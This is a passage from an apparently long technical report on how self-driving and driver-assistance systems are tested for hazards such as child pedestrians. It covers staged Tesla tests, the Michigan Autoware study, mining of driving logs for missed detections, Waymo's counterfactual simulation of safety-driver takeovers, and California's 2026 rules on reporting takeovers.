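Some viewers objected that a human couldn't have stopped in time either. That depends on how far ahead the mannequin appeared, which the Dawn Project didn't say in its announcement. At 20 mph, a car with a half-second delay needs 9.5 m to stop, and a human who takes 1.5 s to react needs about 18 m. If the mannequin appeared 8 m ahead, the collision was unavoidable at that speed and isn't evidence that the car braked slowly.

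The school bus makes this objection much weaker, because a driver who obeyed its stop sign would never have reached the mannequin, no matter when it came out. Streetsblog USA reports that the bus driver switched on the lights as the Tesla was accelerating from a few hundred yards away, so the car had plenty of time to respond. Passing the bus was the more serious failure, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the mannequin.

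The test is also only indirect evidence about Tesla's robotaxis. A human sat at the wheel and deliberately did nothing. Dnistran reports that Musk claimed the robotaxis used the same software as any new Model Y, but NewsNation reports that he said their software would be different. Tesla didn't respond to NewsNation's request for comment.

Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses too, although O'Dowd earlier told Streetsblog USA that Waymo hadn't had this kind of trouble.

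### Fog, painted walls and emergency braking

In March 2025, the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober published a video in which a Tesla Model Y faced six staged hazards at about 40 mph. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, rather than FSD. It stopped for a child mannequin standing in the road, one that moved out suddenly and one in front of bright lights. It hit the mannequin in thick artificial fog and heavy artificial rain, and drove through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead.

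A car with lidar stopped every time, but Luminar, which makes lidar, supplied that car and had an obvious interest in the result. Tesla's supporters objected that Rober should have used FSD, and that Autopilot appeared to switch off just before the car reached the wall. The video shows that a camera-based system can stop for a child in clear air and hit one in fog. It isn't evidence about FSD, and measuring how often either car fails would take many more runs.

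Automatic emergency braking has been tested for longer. In 2019 AAA, the American motoring association, tested four new models with a child dummy that came out from between two parked cars. At 20 mph, the cars hit it in 89% of runs. Emergency braking seems to have improved by 2022, at least in some models, since the 2022 Teslas avoided the Insurance Institute's child dummies, although the two organisations ran different tests. NHTSA's findings on 2025 models show that the problem remains.

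### Autoware in simulation and on the track

The University of Michigan study *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic than any of these demonstrations. The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system meant for Level 4, mostly in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. They then tried the method with real cars on the track itself.

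One part of the study works like a driving-licence test. It has 14 scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road, each with between 33 and 84 versions. To set the difficulty, the researchers calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. They left out trivial and impossible versions. They ran each remaining version three times, and a single collision meant the car failed the whole scenario.

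Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. (The paper's introduction gives eight, but its detailed results list six.) It passed 499 of the 723 versions of those scenarios, or 69%, so the strict pass rule explains part of the poor score, but only part. Some of the failures were severe. Autoware failed all 51 versions in which an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane.

The two pedestrian scenarios are the most relevant to the toddler. Autoware passed all 50 versions in which the pedestrian used a crosswalk but failed 26 of the 33 in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In one of these failures, the pedestrian was 14.7 m away at the start, which the researchers rated as low risk. The car braked only when it was very close, and never harder than 2.5 m/s². Stopping from 20 mph at that rate would take 16 m even with no delay.

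Detection errors can't explain any of these results, because Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact position of everything around the car. It still failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross, much as Uber's design in Tempe had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With real sensors, any detection errors would add to these prediction failures.

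The other part of the study estimates how often Autoware would crash in ordinary traffic. Crashes are so rare in normal driving that the simulator makes other vehicles behave dangerously more often than real ones do, then corrects for this when it counts the crashes. The estimate is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ P(crash | xᵢ)·W(xᵢ), with W(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of simulated trips, P(xᵢ) is how likely trip i would be in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is how likely the simulator makes it. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one real trip in 10,000, but on one simulated trip in ten. Each crash it causes then counts as a thousandth of a crash.

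After about 3,500 laps of the simulated track, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The rate for human drivers, taken from Michigan crash records, was 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one every 333,000 miles. The thousandfold gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because crash records probably omit many minor bumps that a simulator counts, but no plausible correction would make Autoware's driving acceptable.

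These results don't transfer to commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as a system like Waymo's. The figures also come from simulation, although the study included track tests. When the researchers ran Autoware in a real Lincoln on the track with simulated traffic around it, they also saw a variety of crashes, but they didn't calculate a crash rate from those laps.

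They also tested a Tesla Model 3 running FSD 12.5.5 on the track. A child dummy on a low robotic platform crossed the road away from any crosswalk while the car approached at 20 mph. The researchers attached a satellite receiver to the car so that the platform could track its position and speed, which let them time the crossing without Tesla's help. The Tesla avoided the dummy in all five versions of the test. It also passed five versions of a test in which a dummy vehicle turned across its path.

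### What a failure or a pass proves

A Tesla on FSD stopped for a child dummy every time in Michigan and hit one every time in Austin, at similar speeds. There were few runs, but enough to put useful bounds on the failure rate. The upper bound for runs without a collision is calculated as before. If a car hits the dummy in all n independent runs, the 95% lower bound on its failure rate is 0.05^(1/n).

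| Test | FSD version | Runs with a collision | Plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California racetrack, 2022 | Beta 10.12.2 | 3 of 3, disputed | At least 37% |
| Austin, 2025 | 13.2.9 | 8 of 8 | At least 69% |
| Michigan track, published 2025 | 12.5.5 | 0 of 5 | At most 45% |

If only six of the Austin runs took place, as NewsNation reported, the lower bound for Austin falls to 61%, and the Austin range still doesn't overlap with the Michigan result. If the two tests had the same underlying failure rate, then given eight hits and five passes in total, the chance of all the hits landing in one test and all the passes in the other would be 1 in 1,287.

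Something other than luck therefore explains the difference between the results. It could be the software version, how each dummy looked or moved, how late it appeared, or the presence of the bus. The newer software did worse, but nobody ran both versions in the same scene, so this doesn't show that Tesla's software had deteriorated.

The Austin test shows that the failure was reproducible for that version in that scene. The runs came one after another on the same street, so they are strong evidence about that street on that morning but weaker evidence about other streets. The Dawn Project says it first warned Tesla about the failure to pass a stopped bus correctly in November 2022, and The Dawn Project (2025) reported the same behaviour from version 13 in February 2025. A fault that a group can reproduce after years of updates is unlikely to be caused by one particular setup, though only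 a new test would show whether a later version still has it.

No number of runs on a track gives a crash rate on the road. The rate of collisions per mile is

r = Σ λᵢ·fᵢ

where λᵢ is how often a car meets version i of the hazard and fᵢ is the fraction of those encounters in which it hits the child. A track test estimates one value of f. Suppose FSD would hit the child in every scene like the one in Austin. If a car met that scene once every 10 million miles, it would hit a child that often without a human to intervene. If it met the scene once every billion miles, the collisions would be a hundred times rarer, and the result on the track would look exactly the same.

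O'Dowd told Streetsblog USA that the failure in Austin was "not a rare case" because his team had repeated the test many times. Those runs show that the failure is common in the scene his team staged, which may itself be rare on the road.

Selective publication does more damage to evidence of safety than to evidence of a fault, provided that the tester reports every run of the scene it publishes. If a campaign group tried fifty scenes and published only the one in which the car failed, it would mislead readers about how many scenes the car handles badly, but the failure would still be real. A company that tried fifty scenes and published only the passes would hide the failures that a buyer or regulator needs to know about. In Austin, dozens of people watched, which made it hard to leave out a run, even if they didn't all count the same number.

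A pass also applies only to the conditions tested. Autoware's 50 successes at a crosswalk would have been a very poor guide to how it would handle the same pedestrian a little farther down the road, and the Model Y in Rober's video stopped for a mannequin until he added fog. To claim more than a pass in one scene, a tester has to vary the scene, starting with changes that might confuse the software, such as removing the crosswalk.

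### Whether a car may ignore a dummy

After the Austin test, some people argued that the car might have recognized that the mannequin wasn't a child. Dnistran reports that at least one of them posted a video of a Tesla on FSD stopping properly for a real child. If they are right, the hits are weak evidence of how the car would respond to a real child. Braking hard for every inflatable toy would also be a nuisance and sometimes a danger to the traffic behind.

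This is a reasonable objection to a crude dummy. Tesla's system relies on cameras, so the dummy's radar echo and lidar reflections don't matter, but its face, clothes and stiff legs might. The Dawn Project used mannequins, but its announcement about Austin includes no measurements of how closely they resembled a child.

Because hitting a child is so much worse than stopping needlessly, a car should drive on only when it is almost certain that the figure ahead isn't a child, not merely when it is unsure. That certainty is especially hard to justify when a child-sized figure is crossing beside a stopped school bus. A careful human driver would brake there even if they suspected a prank.

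The car's behaviour doesn't fit the explanation well either. According to Dnistran, it braked to a full stop, which suggests that it responded to the mannequin too late rather than ignoring it. An earlier version of FSD also stopped for the child dummy in Michigan, so Tesla's software doesn't always ignore dummies. Even if the car did ignore the mannequin, it should not have passed the bus, which was real.

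Tesla could check the explanation directly in its software's records of the runs. Outsiders could repeat the scene using a standard child dummy with moving legs and then a cardboard box of the same height, releasing each at the same distance. If the car stopped for the standard dummy but hit the mannequin, the mannequin was probably a poor replica. If it hit all three, the testers would have good reason to think it would hit a child.

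## Searching recorded driving for missed hazards

Offline data probing means searching or reprocessing recorded driving to find hazards and errors. A track crew can only stage hazards that somebody has thought of, but a company's recordings may contain others, including some that its cars mishandled without anyone noticing. *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on automating the search, notes that searching petabytes of logs by hand would take far too long, so engineers use software to pick out moments for people to review.

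Offline software can spend minutes on a scene that the car had to interpret in a fraction of a second, and it can also use what the sensors recorded after that moment.

### Where two models disagree

The simplest search reruns old recordings through a newer or larger model and lists the objects on which it disagrees with the car's original software:

1. Run the new model on the raw camera and lidar recordings.
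2. Match each object it detects to an object in the car's log, for example by requiring their centres to be within 1 m of each other.
3. Keep the unmatched objects that last for several frames and lie in or near the car's path.
4. Have a person watch the recording and decide which model was right.

The last step takes a lot of people's time. Suppose the new model wrongly reports a pedestrian near the car's path once every 10 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would produce 400,000 false disagreements a week, and people would need about 1,100 hours to dismiss them at ten seconds each. It makes sense to start with the disagreements that could have mattered most, such as a person in the lane ahead.

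The search can also use more than two models. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, a Waymo study, trained five detectors in the same way from different random starting points. For each object, they calculated the variance of the five confidence scores,

v = (1/5) Σ (sⱼ − s̄)²

where sⱼ is the score from detector j, s̄ is the average, and a detector that misses the object scores 0. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0 give a variance of 0.16, which is high enough to attract attention. If all five detectors miss a toddler, the variance is 0 and she never reaches the list.

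### What later frames reveal

In the earlier example, a robotaxi passes a toddler at the kerb without braking. The car might be going at 25 mph, and its detector might miss her at 40 m but find her at 10 m. Offline software can then start from her position at 10 m, where she is plainly visible, and work backwards through the recording to mark where she was in each earlier frame.

| Time before the car detected her | Distance | Car's log | Label added later |
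|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 40 m | Nothing | Child |
| 1.8 s | 30 m | Nothing | Child |
| 0.9 s | 20 m | Nothing | Child |
| 0.3 s | 13.4 m | Nothing | Child, at the car's stopping distance |
| 0 s | 10 m | Child | Child |

At ten frames a second, the software has added about 27 labels missing from the car's log. Engineers can also use these labels to calculate how much the miss mattered. Assuming the usual half-second delay and braking rate, the car needed 13.4 m to stop, so it detected her 0.3 s too late. If she had been standing in the lane, the car would have hit her at about 16 mph.

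A toddler walking at 1 m/s could have moved 2.7 m in that time, so the software has to trace her position back frame by frame rather than assume she stood still. It also has to check whether anything hid her. Lidar can usually show this, because pulses aimed at her position would have hit whatever was in the way first. If she came out from behind a van when the car was 15 m away, the detector made no error before then, though engineers may still want to know why the car didn't slow down for the van.

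Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe a Waymo labelling system that uses both past and future frames. It detects objects in each frame, links the detections into tracks, and uses all the lidar points on each track to correct the object's position and size. On vehicles in five test recordings, it scored 85.4 out of 100 for average precision, compared with 86.5 for experienced human labellers.

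Pedestrian detection improved less than one might expect from the idea. In the table, a detection is correct only if the detector's box overlaps the true box by at least the share listed.

| System | 50% overlap | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One frame at a time | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| Five frames, with extra computing | 81.8 | 60.6 |
| Whole track, including later frames | 82.9 | 63.7 |

Under the looser rule, using the whole track added only about one point to the five-frame score. The last stage mostly improves position estimates for people the first detector already found. A search for missed children needs to extend a track into frames where the detector found nothing.

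In *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track objects backwards from later frames because an object's early movements are easier to identify once it is clearly visible. They also reconnect broken tracks and remove false detections.

### Children whom both models miss

Labelling from later frames works only if some model detects the child at some point. Qi and colleagues found that their offline system still missed sitting pedestrians and heavily hidden objects. The car's own detector would probably struggle with the same people, and when both models miss someone, comparing their detections won't reveal the error.

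Engineers can try to estimate how many people both models missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the car's software detected 80 children in a set of recordings, the offline model detected 90, and 75 of these were the same children. If the models' misses are independent, the total number of children is about

N = (80 × 90)/75 = 96

The models found 95 different children between them, and the estimated total is 96, so they seem to have missed only one. If the recordings also included 20 children lying down, and neither model could detect anyone in that position, the three counts and the estimate would stay the same, but the true number would be about 116.

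Models that differ more are less likely to miss the same objects. The five detectors in the Waymo study had the same design and training data, so when none of them found an object, that is only weak evidence that nothing was there. A camera model trained on ordinary photographs would be a better check on a lidar detector. People can also watch a random sample of recordings before seeing either model's output.

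### Searching by words or pictures

An engineer who suspects that the cars mishandle people lying on the road can search for recordings of them. Models such as CLIP convert both images and text into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that an image and a matching description have similar vectors. The engineer computes a vector for every recorded image, enters "a person lying on the road", and ranks the images by

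similarity = (a·b)/(|a||b|)

where a is the image's vector and b is the query's. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The query can also be an image, such as a photograph of a toddler dummy lying on a test track.

Searching whole images works even if the car didn't detect anybody, but it can easily miss small objects. A toddler lying 50 m away is about nine pixels tall in the camera image described earlier. Common versions of CLIP shrink an image to 224 pixels across, which would leave the toddler about one pixel tall. Searching the image in small overlapping pieces avoids this but requires many more vectors.

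*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested text searches with 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds each. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of matching recordings that a method finds and the share of non-matching ones that it rejects. Comparing CLIP vectors for each tracked object scored 51.1%, while guessing scores 50%.

Many of the descriptions involved movement, such as a car accelerating while changing lanes, which a single image can't show. CLIP would probably do better at finding a person lying on the road. Davidson and colleagues got much better results by having a language model turn each description into a short program. The program combined ready-made functions, such as one that picks out turning vehicles, and ran on the tracks of everything around the car. It scored 71.8% with automatically generated tracks and 81.1% with tracks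 labelled by people. This gain came entirely from better tracks, and the program can't find a person who is missing from the tracks, however it is changed.

Cao and colleagues added a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check things that tracks don't record, such as what a pedestrian is doing or whether she is hidden from view. Their system also runs each program on real recordings and uses the results to correct it. Together with the better tracks, these changes raised balanced accuracy from 68.0% to 79.8% in their own tests. In the 2026 competition they entered, the highest figure on the leaderboard was 80.75%, from another team.

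Even that isn't accurate enough to find something very rare without a lot of human review. Suppose 10 clips in a million show a person lying on the road, and a search correctly classifies 80% of both matching and non-matching clips. It will return eight of the ten, along with about 200,000 clips that don't show this. Ranking the results helps, because reviewers can start with the best matches and stop when they run out of time.

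### Ranking by how unusual something is

A text search requires a guess about what to look for. Jiang and colleagues instead ranked objects by how unusual they were. Their detector described each object with a set of numbers, and a second model, called a normalizing flow, learned how common each combination of numbers was. The rareness score was

r = −log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability density that the flow model assigned to object x. The highest-scoring objects included truck ramps, a motorcycle underneath a trailer, and some boxes that human labellers had drawn incorrectly.

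They tested the method on vehicles, using those over 7 m long as a stand-in for rare ones. Each method chose the same number of vehicle tracks for people to label:

| How the tracks were chosen | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, leaving out distant or sparsely scanned objects | 24.6% |
| Rareness score | 30.6% |
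| Rareness score, with the same objects left out | 31.9% |

Retraining with the chosen tracks raised the score for large vehicles from 43.6 to 57.1. A detector trained on human labels for every vehicle scored 60.2. Jiang and colleagues needed labels for only about 10% of the recordings and 3% of the remaining tracks.

Choosing the vehicles that the detector got most wrong didn't help, because many of them were far away or hidden. A detector learns little from more examples of vehicles that reflect only a few laser pulses, so the filter kept only objects within 50 m that had more than 200 lidar points.

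The same filter would work badly in a search for endangered children. With the lidar described earlier, a six-year-old about 0.3 m wide would reflect roughly 45 pulses at 50 m, and would reflect 200 only within about 24 m. The filter would therefore discard children at most of the distances at which a driver would want to start slowing down. A more basic limitation is that the rareness score applies only to objects the detector has found.

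*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) ranks whole scenes using written descriptions. A language model lists the items in each description, and the system scores each item by inverse document frequency, a measure from text search. In its usual form this is log(N/n), where N is the number of scenes and n is the number whose descriptions mention the item. In a million scenes, an item mentioned in half of them would score 0.7, and one mentioned in ten would score 11.5. A hazard missing from the description, such as a toddler, adds nothing to the scene's score. After ranking and manual checks, the researchers kept 1,000 scenes.

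### Rules that make a car upload a recording

A company can run these searches only on recordings it has. Tesla can't collect everything from its customers' cars, which generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, according to Teslarati's report of an account by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software. In 2021, Tesla had a collection of about a million ten-second clips that took up 1.5 petabytes, according to NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer. At the same amount of data per second, one day of the fleet's driving would take up about 1,600 times as much space.

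Tesla therefore sends rules, called triggers, to its cars. An engineer might write a rule such as "a pedestrian appears within 10 m and was not there half a second earlier". The car checks the rule as it drives and saves the few seconds around any match for upload. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter about AI, reported that Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers in 2021.

Cars ran a new model in "shadow mode", in which it made predictions without controlling the car. Engineers studied its mistakes, adjusted the triggers to collect similar cases, labelled the clips, retrained the model, sent it back to the cars and repeated the process. The labelling software used later frames, so it could mark a pedestrian's position even while a passing vehicle hid her. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021) reports that Tesla collected and labelled 10,000 clips this way within a week.

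Tesla still appeared to be using triggers for rare cases in October 2025, according to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate Full Self-Driving*, a commercial blog post. The post doesn't include the number of triggers or any measure of how many rare cases they miss.

A trigger based on detected pedestrians won't fire for a pedestrian the car doesn't detect. Triggers based on hard braking, sudden swerves or human takeovers can catch some of these cases because they don't depend on the detector, but they would miss an undetected toddler who stayed at the kerb while the car drove past. Cars can also upload a small random sample of their recordings, which would contain few hazards but would let engineers estimate how much the triggers miss.

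### How Waymo and Motional selected rare situations

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its driving logs for rare situations to include in a public dataset. Waymo used rules to find situations such as a partly hidden pedestrian crossing the road or debris that could damage the car. The rules used automatically generated labels for objects, tracks, maps and predicted movements. Waymo also used Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to search for particular unusual objects.

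In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed these and kept 30%, which is about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the original driving. The published dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories. (The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but that many segments come to about 22.)

The 0.03% covers only the situations the search found. To estimate what it missed, reviewers could watch a random sample of the discarded driving. If they watched 1,000 miles and found nothing, up to 0.3% of the discarded miles could still contain a rare situation under the 3/m rule. That is about 19,000 miles, or nine times as many as the search found.

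Training on the selected segments raised a simple model's score slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Xu and colleagues based the score on how closely the model's planned path matched paths that experts had rated from 0 to 10. The training set has only 2,037 segments, so the small gain isn't strong evidence against the approach.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, gave a vision-language model a larger role. They started with driving logs that engineers at Motional had already filtered, and divided the logs into 30-second clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 using the front-camera video. Human experts reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them as valid rare situations. The final dataset has 20,000 clips.

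That percentage measures how often the model was right about the clips it selected, not how many dangerous clips it rated below 5.

Huang and colleagues also kept a clip only if the unusual event changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This is sensible for a dataset about driving decisions, because a strange object far from the road is of little use for training a planner. But the rule excludes hazards that the car failed to detect. If a car drives past a toddler at the kerb without reacting, the clip is left out.

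Researchers could search for missed hazards by asking a model to find clips in which the car should have slowed but didn't. People would have to check the model's answers. When Huang and colleagues had Gemini judge whether other actions would have been safe in each scene, experts agreed with 76.11% of its judgements and corrected the rest.

### When there are too few children to measure

Engineers can measure a possible weakness by calculating performance on a slice, or subset, of the data, such as pedestrians under one metre tall. The Waymo detector trained on every human label scored 89.5 on all vehicles, 90.0 on regular-sized ones and 60.2 on large ones. The large vehicles barely affected the overall score because 96% of the vehicles were regular-sized.

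To build the slice, engineers need each person's height from human or offline labels. If they use the detections in the car's own log, the slice will leave out everyone the car missed, and the measured miss rate will be zero. They also have to separate toddlers from seated or crouching adults, who can also be under a metre tall.

Even then, there may be too few children for a useful estimate. If the detector misses 10% of the children in a slice, the 95% range for its true miss rate depends on how many there were:

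| Children | Missed | Plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2% to 27% |
| 300 | 30 | 7% to 14% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 9% to 11% |

Each child counts once, however many frames they appear in, because frames of the same child aren't independent. Slices shrink quickly as engineers make them more specific. If 10% of the 3,000 children were out at night and 1% of those were lying down, only three would remain. Engineers who compare 100 slices with the average should also expect about five to look significantly different at the 5% level by chance.

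Recordings from outside the fleet can add some cases. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns single-camera videos of rare events into recordings with views all around the car, and reports that training on these recordings made driving models more robust in simulation. The method generates whatever the original camera didn't film, so the extra views are weak evidence of what was beside the car.

Engineers can also insert a synthetic child into a real recording. They choose a recording of an ordinary street with nobody in the lane and place a three-dimensional model of a toddler in the scene. Software draws the model into each camera image at the right size, with matching light and shadow, and hides any part that is behind a parked car. It also calculates which lidar pulses would have hit the model and replaces their recorded echoes with earlier ones. The engineers then run the car's perception software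 on the altered recording.

Engineers who add a synthetic child to a scene know exactly where she is, so they don't need a second model to find her, and they can detect a miss even if a second model would also have missed her. They can also make as many cases as they like. If the detector misses her at 40 m on 100 of 1,000 different streets, its miss rate for that synthetic child at that distance on similar streets is probably between 8% and 12%.

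The miss rate for real children could be quite different, because a synthetic toddler's edges might look wrong and cause the detector to miss her or to find her. The recordings contain plenty of real adults, so engineers can check for this by inserting synthetic adults and comparing the miss rates for the two groups at the same distance. A close match would be encouraging, though the software might still draw toddlers less realistically than adults.

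The car in an altered recording keeps driving as it did when it was recorded, even if the software would now have braked for an inserted child at 30 m. The recording can therefore test whether the car would have detected the child, but testing whether it would have stopped requires a simulator in which the car can change its path and speed.

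## What human interventions reveal and conceal

An intervention marks a moment when a person thought something was wrong or the car's software flagged a possible problem, so engineers can find that moment without searching the whole recording. But people often intervene when the car would have coped, and sometimes fail to intervene when it wouldn't have. Engineers use simulators to estimate what the car would have done if a human hadn't intervened.

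### Who intervenes, and what the record contains

A disengagement occurs when a human takes over from an automated driving system or the system hands back control. Requests for remote help and drivers' corrections to driver-assistance systems are also interventions, but they leave different records.

| Intervention | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver's takeover | A test driver brakes because a toddler is near the kerb | A trained person's judgement that the car might do something wrong |
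| System-initiated handover | The car reaches the edge of its map and alerts the driver | A problem that the software recognised |
| Request to a remote assistant | A robotaxi stops at a blocked street and requests advice | A situation in which the software was uncertain |
| Customer's correction of driver assistance | An owner steers further away from a parked truck | A difference between what the driver wanted and what the system did |

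The last trip of Uber's test car in Tempe included both kinds of disengagement. According to the NTSB, about 19 minutes before the crash the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, tagged the event on a tablet and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. She caused the second disengagement herself by taking control 0.02 s before the car hit the pedestrian.

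A remote assistant advises a self-driving car, while a remote driver steers and brakes it from a distance. In 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* stated that Waymo's remote staff only advised its cars and never drove them.

Customers' corrections are the hardest to interpret. An owner may brake because the car is about to hit someone or because she wants to stop for coffee, and the two recordings may look much the same.

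### From a takeover to a test case

A safety driver often has to act before she can know whether the car would have failed. Suppose a toddler is standing in the lane and the car is doing 25 mph. With the usual half-second delay, the car needs 13.4 m to stop. A human who takes 1.5 s to react needs 24.6 m. If she waits to see whether the car brakes, she will be too late, so a good safety driver will take over from many cars that would have stopped.

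Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo used counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. A full analysis goes roughly like this:

1. Save the recording from several seconds before the takeover until the danger has passed, along with the car's position, speed and software version.
2. Start the same software in a simulator from the moment before the takeover, and let it continue driving.
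3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user. If it does, replace that person's recorded movement with a model of how they would have reacted.
4. If the two still collide, estimate the severity from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.
5. Find the cause. For example, engineers can give the planner the toddler's true position. If the car now stops, the fault was probably in detection or tracking.
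6. Add the case to the tests for future software.

The takeover was unnecessary if the software would have detected the toddler at 20 m, but detection at only 10 m would have been too late to avoid hitting her.

These can be difficult to tell apart because the human's braking changes what the sensors record. If she stops the car 15 m from a toddler, the sensors never record the toddler from 10 m. The simulator has to either generate that view or give the software the toddler's position directly, and giving the position would hide a detection failure.

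The model of other people's reactions matters just as much. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind, which never had to brake in reality, drives through it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the simulator needs to model that reaction.

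Suppose a vehicle is following 15 m behind the car, both are doing 25 mph, and both brake at 8 m/s². If the driver behind reacts in 1 s, she stops with almost 4 m to spare. If she takes 1.5 s, she hits the car at about 12 mph. Waymo's published results used models that gave a single response to each situation, so each case counted as either a contact or no contact. A probabilistic model would simulate many reaction times. If 30% of them led to a collision, the takeover would count as 0.3 of a contact.

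Waymo calibrated its models on human collisions and near-collisions. A model of an adult pedestrian who steps back from an approaching car would poorly predict how a toddler behaves, and relying on it could make a takeover that involved real danger look harmless.

A takeover can also make things worse. In an earlier Uber incident that the NTSB describes, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Only a simulation could estimate whether the software would have avoided both vehicles.

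### Waymo's 6.1 million miles in Phoenix

Schwall and colleagues, all Waymo employees, applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators. They also included 65,000 miles driven without a human driver from January 2019 to September 2020. They counted every actual contact, however slight, and every contact the simulator predicted after a takeover.

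| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury (S0) | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, no airbag (S1) | 1 | 8 |
| The same, with an airbag going off in any vehicle (S1) | 3 | 5 |
| More serious (S2 and S3) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 contacts counted as simulated had really happened, after a takeover. The simulator predicted that they would have been somewhat worse without the takeover, so the researchers counted the predicted version.

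Three of the actual crashes were serious enough to set off an airbag, and including simulated crashes raises the total to eight. Four times, a Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time, and the simulator predicted a collision if the operator had not. None of the actual crashes happened this way.

Schwall and colleagues emphasise that in nearly all 47 contacts, someone else made a mistake or broke a traffic rule. That is relevant to blame, but a company can still learn from a situation that its car would have handled badly four times.

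The most serious case was a simulated crash with a vehicle turning left across the Waymo car's path, which came close to the S2 category. In another simulated crash, a vehicle drove the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night and hit the Waymo car at 29 mph after it had stopped. The researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and wouldn't react. That seems reasonable, but a different assumption could have removed the crash from the table.

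The study contains little evidence about children. No Waymo car struck a pedestrian or cyclist, even in simulation. In the only three contacts, one actual and two simulated, a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into the side of a stationary car. By the 3/m rule, having no such collisions in 6.1 million miles is still consistent with a rate as high as one every 2 million miles. At the rate in Waymo's later driverless record, 6.1 million miles would produce an average of only 0.16 crashes that injured a pedestrian, so the study was far too small to measure this risk.

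The results also depend on Waymo's own models, which outsiders can't inspect. But Waymo did publish simulated contacts that nobody else could have known about. It also ran each simulation with the software that was in the car at the time of the takeover. Newer software would have looked better partly because engineers had already used these takeovers to improve it.

### Why raw counts mislead

Companies and journalists have often compared self-driving cars by miles per disengagement. This is a poor measure of safety, partly because definitions of disengagement vary. Schwall and colleagues count every end to automated driving, whatever the reason, and found that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. If that share applies to the Phoenix data, the 27 takeovers that averted a predicted contact imply more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles.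 A definition limited to dangerous situations would count far fewer disengagements over the same driving.

Safety drivers also differ in how early they act. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure will record more interventions, and its testing will probably become safer. If it rewards drivers for having few interventions, they may wait longer to act, and the company will look better while exposing people to more danger.

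Differences in routes can make the company whose cars need fewer takeovers on every type of road look worse overall. Suppose company A's cars need a takeover every 2,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 on highways, while company B's need one twice as often on both. Each company drives 100,000 miles, but A does 90% of its driving in the city and B does 90% on highways. A would average about 46 takeovers and B 19.

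| Company | City takeovers | Highway takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0.5 | About 2,200 |
| B | 10 | 9 | About 5,300 |

B appears to be more than twice as good, although its cars are half as good on either kind of road.

### What California now requires

California used to require every company testing on its roads to file an annual disengagement report. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced that report in rules approved on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

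The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies testing with a safety driver to file monthly reports of every driver takeover caused by a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The reports must give the time, place and cause of each failure. Companies can't leave one out because their own simulation predicted no crash, and the DMV can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds beforehand.

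The requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect. If they took effect on the day of approval, it has applied since 26 August 2026. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* also covers Level 3 cars already on sale, though makers of privately owned cars don't have to give times or places.

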